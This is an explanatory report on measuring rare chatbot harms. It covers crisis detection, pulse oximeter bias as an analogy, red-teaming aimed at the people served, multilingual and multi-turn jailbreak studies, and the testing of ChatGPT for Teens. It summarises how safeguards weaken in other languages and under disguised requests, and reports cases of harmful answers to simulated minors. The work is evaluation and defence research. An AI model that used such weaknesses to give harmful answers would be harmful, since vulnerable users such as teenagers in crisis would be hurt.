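### How OpenAI measures rare conversations

Chatbot developers have an enormous number of conversations to study, but very few involve a crisis. To measure how ChatGPT handles psychosis, suicide risk and emotional dependence, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and combined estimates from live traffic, tests on deliberately difficult cases, and ratings by clinicians.

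Live traffic comes from the real population, but the developer first has to find the relevant conversations. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (also called sensitivity).

False alarms distort the measured failure rate as well as the head count. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a user in a psychotic crisis, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Only about 8% of flagged messages will come from users in crisis. If the chatbot responds badly to one in ten of those messages and well to all the others, its failure rate among flagged messages will be about 0.8%, although its failure rate for users in crisis is 10%. Human reviewers can correct this by checking a sample of the flagged messages.

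The messages the detector missed are harder to check. In this example, they make up about one in 100,000 unflagged messages, so by the rule of three a reviewer would have to read 300,000 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The missed messages may also differ from the ones it caught. A detector that recognises explicit statements of distress will overlook people who only hint at it, and the chatbot may serve those people worst.

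OpenAI's sets of difficult cases avoid this shortage. Each set has more than 1,000 conversations, picked because they are likely to provoke a bad response, and OpenAI says that the error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. The table compares two 2025 versions of GPT-5. An automated grader scored the difficult cases.

| | Good responses, older version | Good responses, newer version | Fall in bad responses, difficult cases | Fall in bad responses, live traffic |
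|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

Results on the difficult cases and on live traffic both suggest an improvement, but for two of the three topics the improvement was larger on the difficult cases. Choosing cases because the old version failed on them can exaggerate progress. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a new version that is no better will still tend to score higher.

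OpenAI's figures also leave out how common bad responses were in live traffic, which the formula for expected harm requires. They give only the percentage by which those responses fell. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the second system would hurt a tenth as many people as the first.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. They found 39% to 52% fewer bad responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. If each response has one correct rating and clinicians make mistakes independently, this agreement implies that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time.

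Ratings with that many mistakes can't confirm a low failure rate. If the chatbot failed 1% of the time and a clinician misjudged 15% of responses, the clinician would report a failure rate of about 16%. Taking the majority view of three clinicians would cut misjudged responses to about 6%. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion about what a distressed person should hear, and adding raters would not remove those differences.

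### Instruments that fail unseen in one group

A larger sample doesn't help if the measuring instrument errs more often for one group. The 2020 study of pulse oximeters found such a difference by comparing fingertip readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. It counted how often a patient's true oxygen saturation was below 88% when the fingertip reading was 92% to 96%, which seems fairly safe. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

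Nobody could have seen the difference without the blood samples, because the readings looked normal. An overall average would also have hidden it, because white patients supplied nearly four in five of the measurements. The rate for all the Michigan patients in the comparison was 5.3%, much closer to the figure for white patients.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models of pulse oximeter that England's health service had lent to COVID patients at home. They studied 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, measured skin colour with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity, and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would have included. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

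That small difference had large effects. When a patient's true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. The patients were on ventilators, so the rates for people at home may differ.

A small bias in a pulse oximeter can cause many more missed cases. Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92%, the device's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and no one calls a doctor if the reading is above 94%. An unbiased device misses this patient 16% of the time, while one that reads 1.5 points too high does so 40% of the time. The industry's usual measure of accuracy, which combines bias and random error, is 2.0 points for the first device and 2.5 for the second, both within the 3-point limit that US regulators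 recommend. Martin and colleagues found that neither this measure nor the average bias adequately reflected the differences in missed cases.

### What regulators have done about oximeters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients and doctors in 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, it then held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024 and published draft guidance in January 2025. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test each device on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least 25% in each of three skin-tone groups, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. These minimum shares are close to the equal split that suits protecting the worst-served group.

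The draft also requires the average error to differ between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85% and by less than 3.5 points when it is from 70% to 85%. This would catch the worst devices, but one that read 1 point too high on dark skin and had no bias on light skin could pass. In the calculation above, that device would miss 31% of dark-skinned patients instead of 16%.

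The 3,000 readings also provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would, because about twenty come from each person and are affected by that person's skin and circulation. The darkest group could contain as few as 38 people. If the device worked well on all 38, the rule of three would still allow serious errors in up to about 8% of similar people. Healthy volunteers don't have the poor circulation that can distort readings in very sick patients. For children under 12, the FDA says adult results may not be enough and recommends extra samples.

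Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick and other researchers called the FDA's draft guidelines a great step forward but warned that they could have unintended harmful effects unless refined. The researchers noted that the first reports of the problem were nearly 40 years old.

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters is still not final. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it among documents "under construction". Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, below guidance on AI-enabled devices. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

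The international standard changed sooner. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, sets a stricter limit on overall error, and makes manufacturers calculate how much the bias varies with pigmentation.

It's less clear how much harm the hidden errors have caused. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, concludes that undetected low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients and that patients who have it fare worse. It finds too little evidence to say firmly whether the harm differs by race.

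Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance towards a diagnosis of sleep apnoea only if the patient's oxygen reading drops by a set amount. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, in two large groups of participants, the share of disturbances with an oxygen drop of at least 4% was about 20% lower in Black than in white participants. When the researchers scored the same disturbances by heart rate, they found no comparable difference. Ali Azarbarzin, who led the study, wants the measurements to be accurate for everyone and does not propose separate thresholds by race. A program trained on the oxygen-based scores to diagnose sleep apnoea would learn to miss the same disturbances in Black patients, and a test against those scores would count its misses as correct.

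## Aiming red-teaming at the people served

Red-teamers search within a fixed list of harms, for instance by trying thousands of ways to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. They also look for harms missing from the list. Machines are good at the first job because it takes speed and persistence, but finding missing harms depends on knowing the people served.

Suppose the testers of the dosing chatbot list two failures to look for, wrong tablet doses for adults and wrong weight-based doses for babies. In a country where parents buy fever syrup in several strengths and measure it with a kitchen spoon, the right number of millilitres for one strength may be an overdose of another. An automated search through that list could run for a long time without trying this case, but a local pharmacist might raise it early.

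### The threat-model coverage gap

Gaikwad traces the threat-model coverage gap to benchmark designers, most of whom work in English and assume US or UK law and Western institutions. Automated attackers are better than human ones at finding failures on those benchmarks. Gaikwad argues that this comparison measures only how well each searches the designers' list of threats, so it doesn't show that companies no longer need human testers, as some readers conclude.

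Besides the drug trials and pulse oximeters, Gaikwad cites a precedent from cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged a system's security by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Researchers from outside the field later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a device took to compute or how much current it drew. Better mathematics would not have led to either discovery.

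A few well-chosen histories can't show how common such gaps are, so Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The experiment used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model, Llama Guard 3, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

| Unsafe responses | English | Five other languages together |
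|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 (4.4%) |
| Requests with a passage of background text | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 (19.2%) |
| All | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 (9.3%) |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But by the rule of three, 75 English answers without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 4%. The 375 responses in other languages answer translations of the same 75 requests, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate cases would. No speaker of those languages checked the labels. The highest rates, 24% for Yoruba and Swahili requests with background text, come from six failures each.

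Every request also came from an English list, so the experiment suggests that a model's safeguards against known harms weaken in other languages, but it can't reveal harms missing from the list.

### Longer conversations and other languages

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) studied the language effect on a larger scale in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. Their system, MM-ART, held automated five-turn conversations on harmful topics with six models in seven languages. On average, the models gave at least one unsafe answer in 41% of English conversations, 45% to 53% of those in Spanish, French or German, and 59% to 71% of those in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

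Gaikwad quotes the study's most striking figure, that models showed up to 195% more failures outside English. That number combines the effects of language and conversation length. Without the two smallest models, the rates were:

| | After the first answer | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

The 195% is the increase from 21% to 62%. For conversations of the same length, the Japanese rate was still 62% to 72% higher than the English one. Poor machine translation probably does not explain the gap, because when Singhania and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same opening prompts in four languages, the rates differed by less than five points.

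The study also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gave unsafe answers in 27% of English conversations but to none of Gaikwad's 75 single requests. The prompts and judges differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who asked only single questions in English could have thought the model much safer than it was. Singhania and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 flagged only a fifth to a quarter as many conversations as their preferred judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their manual review suggested that it missed many real violations. Gaikwad used a version of Llama Guard too, so the true rates of unsafe answers in that experiment may be higher, including in English.

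### Testing the filters in African languages

Many operators add a guard model, a separate program that checks conversations against safety rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in this role. Its tests started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written for a Google project. GPT-5 wrote rules to suit each question and its setting, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations into African languages.

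Fourteen of the fifteen models did worse when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. The best of them on translated material fell from 98 to 81 on the F1 score (out of 100), and one of the guard models fell from 95 to 52. The share of conversations that the models misjudged ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

The experts supplied only the starting questions, and models produced nearly everything else. Native speakers checked 20 examples in each of four languages. The researchers then discarded poor translations, which left 39 test items in Nyanja and led them to drop an eleventh language, Tumbuka. This was reasonable quality control, but it excluded speakers of the language that machines handle worst, and an operator could easily read the result as covering them.

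### Harms that were missing from the list

Work with disabled people gives better evidence of missing harms. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) ran five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and tested models by hand, without starting from an existing list of harms. They identified twelve categories of harm, including pity, worse answers once a user mentions a disability, and responses that reinforce a harmful pattern of thought. For example, if someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside, a thorough answer would reinforce their fear.

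Microsoft researchers wrote 175 prompts and collected responses from three models. People with experience of disability, AI testing or both judged 23.6% of the responses harmful. Ordinary questions with no hostile intent produced harmful responses 13.9% of the time. Two automated filters, built mainly to catch hateful or prohibited content, flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful responses.

The judges disagreed about 27% of the responses, most often on matters such as pity, about which disabled people hold different views. All the prompts were in English, and the workshops recruited through an employee network, so they probably included few people without jobs. Still, workshop participants found types of failure that a search for slurs or dangerous instructions would have missed.

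Few testers seem to work this way. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Most assessed risk for a generic population and did not ask who would suffer the harm. Nineteen tested only single questions, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science. Those who reused datasets generally inherited the datasets' definitions of harm. One interviewee who built a dataset about stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so companies' own teams may do better. But in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta report that most employees who do this work have little training in language, culture, history,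 law or ethics.

### Who writes the tests and who judges the answers

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules, sometimes by producing hate speech or stereotypes about a named group. Other participants judged the conversations. Judges from the targeted group flagged 50% of the hate speech conversations as violations, while other judges flagged 41%. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Judges from the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

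Testers from the targeted group provoked violations in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaikwad cites *STAR* as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. *STAR* supports this claim for judging answers but not for provoking violations. It also assigned testers the rule to attack, so it could not show who would think of a new kind of harm.

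*STAR* also compared its topics with those of two earlier red-teaming projects and of conversations that real users had flagged as bad. About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, compared with fewer than 1% of those in the three red-teaming sets. Some mismatch is expected, because users may flag an answer for being unhelpful rather than dangerous. But harmful advice, such as a wrong dose, would fall into the category that testers mostly ignored. All the testers and judges lived in the US, and only 1% were 65 or older.

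Larger studies of judges have found modest differences between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. In simulated panels of five, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged, among the 450 images tagged for bias, 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would have passed. The researchers had picked images that divided earlier raters, so a random set would probably show smaller gaps.

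Age matters more in the toxic-content ratings that *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) also analyses, where religion, age and sexuality had the clearest effects. All these studies measure how harmful something looks to people, which is a suitable measure for insults but not for advice about drug doses. A 30-year-old pharmacist can judge a drug interaction in an 80-year-old better than most 80-year-olds can. A developer therefore needs members of the group to judge offence and humiliation, and people who treat or care for the group to judge physical injury.

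### Dividing the red team's time

To plan its testing, a developer can first list the groups served, including infants. For each group, it estimates the share of exposures, the severity of an error, and the uncertainty, meaning the highest failure rate that existing tests can't rule out. By the rule of three, that rate is about 1% after 300 test cases without a failure and 3% after 100. Multiplying the three numbers gives the most harm the group could plausibly be suffering unnoticed. The developer then divides testers' time among the groups in proportion to that harm. This differs from the earlier rule for dividing test cases, which aims to estimate total harm precisely.

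Suppose the dosing chatbot launches in two countries whose users ask equal numbers of questions. The first has an older population, and its users speak a language the developer has tested well. The second has a younger population, and its users speak a language the developer has barely tested. The red team has 1,000 hours and keeps 200 in reserve. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Share of country's questions | Severity | Failure rate not ruled out | Possible harm per 10,000 questions | Hours |
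|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older country: healthy adults | 70% | 1 | 1% | 70 | 20 |
| Older country: over-75s on several medicines | 25% | 20 | 1% | 500 | 150 |
| Older country: infants | 5% | 20 | 1% | 100 | 30 |
| Younger country: healthy adults | 70% | 1 | 3% | 210 | 60 |
| Younger country: over-75s on several medicines | 5% | 20 | 3% | 300 | 90 |
| Younger country: infants | 25% | 20 | 3% | 1,500 | 450 |

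Over-75s get three quarters of the red-teaming hours in the older country, while infants get three quarters in the younger one. A developer that copied the older country's plan to the younger country would spend 90 hours on infants there instead of 450. The younger country gets three times as many hours overall, entirely because the developer knows less about how the chatbot behaves in that country's language. Halving the severity score for infants would lower their hours in the younger country to about 320, still more than any other group's.

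The rule gives very small groups little red-teaming time. If dialysis patients asked 0.1% of the younger country's questions, with the same severity of 20, they would get about two hours. A developer that wants to protect the worst-served group as well as reduce total harm should set a minimum for every group, perhaps 20 hours.

In the younger country, parents, nurses and pharmacists who speak the language would first describe how people there treat a child's fever. Automated tools could then produce thousands of variations on each situation, and the same people would judge a sample of the model's answers. Parents and nurses have to stand in for infants, just as adults sometimes pose as teenagers in tests of chatbots. As cases without failures accumulate, the developer can move testing hours to other groups.

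The reserve is for groups and harms that nobody listed. The developer could recruit people in both countries, ask them to use the chatbot as they normally would, with no assigned topic, and have them describe anything that went wrong. They might report that people read the answers aloud to relatives who can't read, and that the relatives remember the dose but forget the warning. The developer then gives each new group its own row in the table and assumes a high failure rate until tests show otherwise.

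The 200-hour figure is a judgement, but the developer can use the results to check whether it was enough. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next report will describe a new problem by taking the share of reports so far whose problem has come up only once. If 8 of 40 reports describe such problems, the chance is about one in five, and the developer should probably extend the search. The estimate applies only to the kind of people already taking part, so a low figure from city dwellers alone would not mean that farmers would find few new problems.

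### Cheaper testing by machine

Automated testing costs less and finds more within a stated list of harms, and Gaikwad recommends it there. Singhania and colleagues also showed that automation can extend a test to new languages without human translators, and the better of their two sets of machine-written opening prompts was more effective than the human-written set. But people had chosen the seven categories of harm and written the examples that the machine imitated, and the machine's prompts were less varied.

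Today's models are much stronger, and a developer can easily ask one to propose groups and harms missing from the developer's list. It should, since some of the suggestions will be good. Gaikwad says the argument would be refuted if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other settings as often as evaluators from those settings do. Until someone shows this, relying on machines alone is risky, and the people most likely to be harmed if it fails had no part in the decision.

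Machines also tend to judge differently from people. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 AI models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. They agreed with one another more than human raters did and avoided the top of the scale. Agreement among machine judges is therefore weak evidence that a response is harmless. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, agreement between a machine judge and human annotators ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.60 in Punjabi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. That gap is small enough for a developer to use machine judges in both languages if speakers of each check a sample.

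### Fixing problems after release

Another objection is that no red team can foresee everything, and developers can fix problems as users report them. Gaikwad accepts that such fixes help. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 using little-used languages. Gaikwad thinks later fixes may partly explain why the new experiment found much lower rates, although the models and prompts also differed.

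Gaikwad replies that some people's incidents are less likely to reach the developer. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain relatively few harms to people in remote or marginalised communities. Suppose the chatbot causes 100 serious dosing errors a year in the older country and 300 in the younger one. If one error in ten leads to a report in the older country and one in a hundred does in the younger, the developer receives ten reports from the older country and three from the younger. It would probably fix the older country's problems first, and responding faster to reports would not correct that order.

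Some harms produce no reports anywhere. The person who asked what could go wrong outdoors, for example, got the list they wanted and may not connect it with a worse month. A developer can find some of these cases by reviewing random conversations in each language. It can also survey users in each country to estimate how many errors go unreported, and give each report more weight where reporting is rare. With those corrections, fixes after release would reach more of the people served, but they would not help a child who has already had the overdose.

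## Setting error limits for a particular population, with teenagers as the case

Once testers have found how a system fails the people it serves, its developer has to decide how often each kind of failure may happen. A limit of zero is unusable because no chatbot recognises every teenager in danger. A limit on the average error rate is no better, since a chatbot that is excellent with homework could meet it while responding poorly to suicidal users. The state laws on frontier AI don't help either, because their definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than fifty victims.

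### Putting the worst errors first

A developer that sets its threshold purely by weighing missed cases against false alarms will accept any missed case if that avoids enough false alarms. For deaths and lasting injuries, it can instead start by naming the harms that should almost never happen and setting a minimum catch rate (sensitivity) for each. It then looks for the threshold that meets these minimums with the fewest false alarms. If that is still more false alarms than staff or users can handle, the developer has to improve the system or stop offering it to that group.

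Suppose a chatbot checks messages from teenagers for signs of a crisis. At a strict threshold it catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. At a loose threshold it catches 95% and wrongly flags 15%. A developer that requires the chatbot to catch at least 95% of crises has to choose the loose threshold, but the number of extra false flags for each extra crisis caught depends on who writes to the chatbot. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 messages.

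| | General chatbot | Youth helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from teenagers in crisis | 200 | 1,500 |
| Crises missed at the loose threshold | 10 | 75 |
| Extra crises caught by loosening | 10 | 75 |
| Extra false alarms from loosening | 980 | 850 |
| False alarms per extra crisis caught | 98 | 11 |

With the same minimum detection rate, the general chatbot raises nearly nine times as many false alarms as the helpline for each extra crisis caught, yet the helpline misses far more teenagers. To miss no more than 10 crises in 10,000 messages, the helpline would need to catch at least 99.3% of crises. The developer therefore has to choose between a fixed percentage, which gives every teenager in crisis the same chance of being noticed, and a fixed number of misses, which requires a higher percentage where crises are common.

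The developer can also set different limits for different responses to the same check. It should tolerate far fewer false alarms when the response is to message a parent than when it is to show a helpline number, because the message can take away a teenager's privacy. If the parent is violent, even a correct alert can put the teenager in danger.

### What changed for users aged 13 to 17

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version runs on the ordinary chatbot, with added settings, instructions and filters.

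Before the launch, parents who linked their account to their child's could already set Quiet Hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. These controls had been available since September 2025. The launch added alerts about eating disorders and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. It also added reminders to take breaks and to do homework with the tutor. OpenAI also tightened its rules for minors, so the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

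### How Common Sense Media rates a risk

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so it could repeat the tests after the launch. The resulting report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch, and rates the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

The institute judges each harm it documents by how likely it is and how bad the consequence would be. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out the combinations:

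| Likelihood of the harm | Negligible consequence | Limited | Considerable | Significant | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |
| Infrequent or occasional | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Probable or expected | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The institute's table always rates a severe harm at least "high", however unlikely it is. The US Department of Defense's safety standard is more lenient, rating an improbable catastrophic hazard as medium risk. The institute does not define its likelihood terms as frequencies, and it treats the table as a guide for expert judgement. It also considers the number of users, because a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can harm a very large number of children in a popular one.

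The institute refuses to average its scores because strengths in some areas could then offset failures in life-or-death ones. This affected the verdict on ChatGPT, which received two ratings of "unacceptable", four of "high" and two of "moderate" across the institute's eight principles. If the five levels were scored from 1 for "minimal" to 5 for "unacceptable", the average would be 4, or "high". The drawback is that a product can improve in many ways without changing its overall rating.

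The institute pays closest attention to five kinds of severe harm, which it calls Red Lines: facilitating suicide or self-harm, facilitating the sexual exploitation of minors, helping a child to get or use dangerous substances, facilitating disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs that are out of touch with reality, as in psychosis. It currently requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because a miss can be fatal. It sets thresholds separately for each test plan, so they could differ for another product.

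The method has no matching limit on false alarms. A chatbot that added a helpline number to every reply would catch 100% of crises. Common Sense Media checked for unnecessary referrals using 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its experts thought none of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but 27 of them drew a referral. It did not count these as failures, though it warned that teenagers who see too many referrals may stop reading them.

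### What the prompts found

The crisis test used 390 mental health prompts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers ran these on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Share of the 201 responses that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any resource (helpline, named type of professional or general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
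| Named a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, only slightly more than before. The three-point fall is about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. The ten-point falls in helplines and professional referrals are harder to attribute to chance.

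Three of the five severe harms were below the 95% line: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource in 88% of warranted cases in both periods, but the share that named a helpline fell from 88% to 77%. For disordered eating, the share with any resource rose from 78% to 83%, but no response named a helpline in either period. The share that named a helpline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use, changes that an overall average would have hidden.

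The institute may have applied its 95% minimum more strictly than its own method implies. The minimum is for clear disclosures, but the institute applied it to every prompt that the psychiatrists thought warranted a resource. The institute also recommends naming a helpline even when a prompt lacks explicit trigger words, which suggests that some of its prompts were not clear disclosures. ChatGPT might have scored higher on the clear ones alone. However, the test was lenient in one respect, because a general medical resource was enough to pass.

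Nearly all the responses to these crisis prompts before the launch contained a follow-up question, often a safety check such as whether the user still felt faint, but only 13% did afterward. The later responses were about half as long but harder to read. On the matched prompts, the reading level rose from about eighth grade to about tenth, although the test accounts belonged to 13-year-olds.

Several protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the main set of tests, although it played along with less obvious prompts, such as a user asking whether it was cheating. It generally gave no methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It declined a 13-year-old character's request for a minimum calorie figure, and when she described fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging, it told her to tell her mother and see a doctor. The institute's clinicians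 judged much of this advice sound. On the severe harms, the chatbot mostly failed by not connecting teenagers with help, and rarely by assisting with the harm itself.

### The dispute over parental alerts

In a separate test, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit disclosures from the start, but no parent account received an alert. In the main tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

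OpenAI replied that much of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which takes several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). This delay could explain the pattern, since the accounts that triggered alerts had been linked for weeks. But the institute found that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI says are necessary, though it did not report how many. Even if only six had, a system that sent alerts 40% of the time would miss six crises in a row less than 5% of the time. The result is strong evidence that the alerts are unreliable on new accounts, but weaker evidence about the cause.

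OpenAI also disputes the finding on referrals. It told Fried that, according to its own larger-scale data, more helplines were displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be right, since ChatGPT named more helplines in the substance-use tests and more teenagers may have written about a crisis. A count of displays does not measure the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a helpline.

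The two sides also disagree about what the safeguards are for. A teenager can leave a Study Hours session by deleting a short tag from the message. The institute calls this a failed parental control, while OpenAI says the design is deliberate.

The institute receives money from companies it evaluates, including OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It says that it alone controls its results, although it lets companies check drafts for factual errors. Any influence from the funding would probably have softened this assessment, so the funding is a poor reason to dismiss a harsh verdict. It is a better reason for caution when a funder's product receives a good rating.

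### What the tests could not show

The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart. If OpenAI changed the underlying model in the meantime, the declines in referrals may have nothing to do with the teen settings. The institute did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with one another, and it left out voice conversations, generated images and group chats. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area.

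Adults wrote the prompts and played the teenagers. The institute's head of AI assessments admits that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product" (Torney, *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*). Real teenagers may hint at a crisis that a tester would state openly, and if so, the true catch rate would be lower. The prompts also came from a list of mental health conditions, so the 74% measures performance on that list. Converting it into a number of teenagers harmed would require knowing how often each kind of message occurs in real use.

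A second watchdog, the nonprofit Centre for Countering Digital Hate, reached a harsher conclusion. It tested ChatGPT with simulated child users and judged 41% of responses harmful, rising to 82% when researchers disguised their requests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the harmful responses included ways to self-harm and drugs that induce vomiting, information that Common Sense Media's testers generally could not obtain. Different prompts and definitions of harm could account for much of the gap. The Centre's test also covered four countries, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that parental alerts varied between them, so results from California alone may not hold for teenagers elsewhere.

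Neither watchdog knows how ChatGPT treats users of different ages in real traffic, but Common Sense Media compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no detectable difference in language or content. OpenAI therefore seems to apply the same limits to users from 13 to 17, although a 13-year-old may need simpler language and a parent involved sooner.

### Sorting teenagers from adults

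Special limits for teenagers protect only the teenagers a system recognises. ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, what they talk about and what age they give. OpenAI acknowledges in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that the estimate is "not perfect". Its stated policy in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) is to apply the safer settings when a user's age is uncertain.

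Suppose 10% of a service's users are teenagers, and an age classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 100,000 users, it flags 9,000 teenagers and 4,500 adults, so a third of the people in teen mode are adults. The other 1,000 teenagers stay in the adult version. The table shows the same classifier on two other invented services.

| Per 100,000 users | Teenagers flagged | Teenagers missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
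|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, 1% teenagers | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 85% |
| General chatbot, 10% teenagers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| Homework app, 60% teenagers | 54,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4% |

Adults who use the office assistant could reasonably call the classifier a nuisance, since more than five in six of the people it flags are adults. On the homework app, very few of the people it flags would be adults, but it would leave sixty times as many teenagers unprotected as on the office assistant.

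Both kinds of error occur in practice. The system OpenAI was developing classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Sherwood News. At that rate, 120,000 of every million teenagers it assessed would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode and objected to giving up privacy to prove their age.

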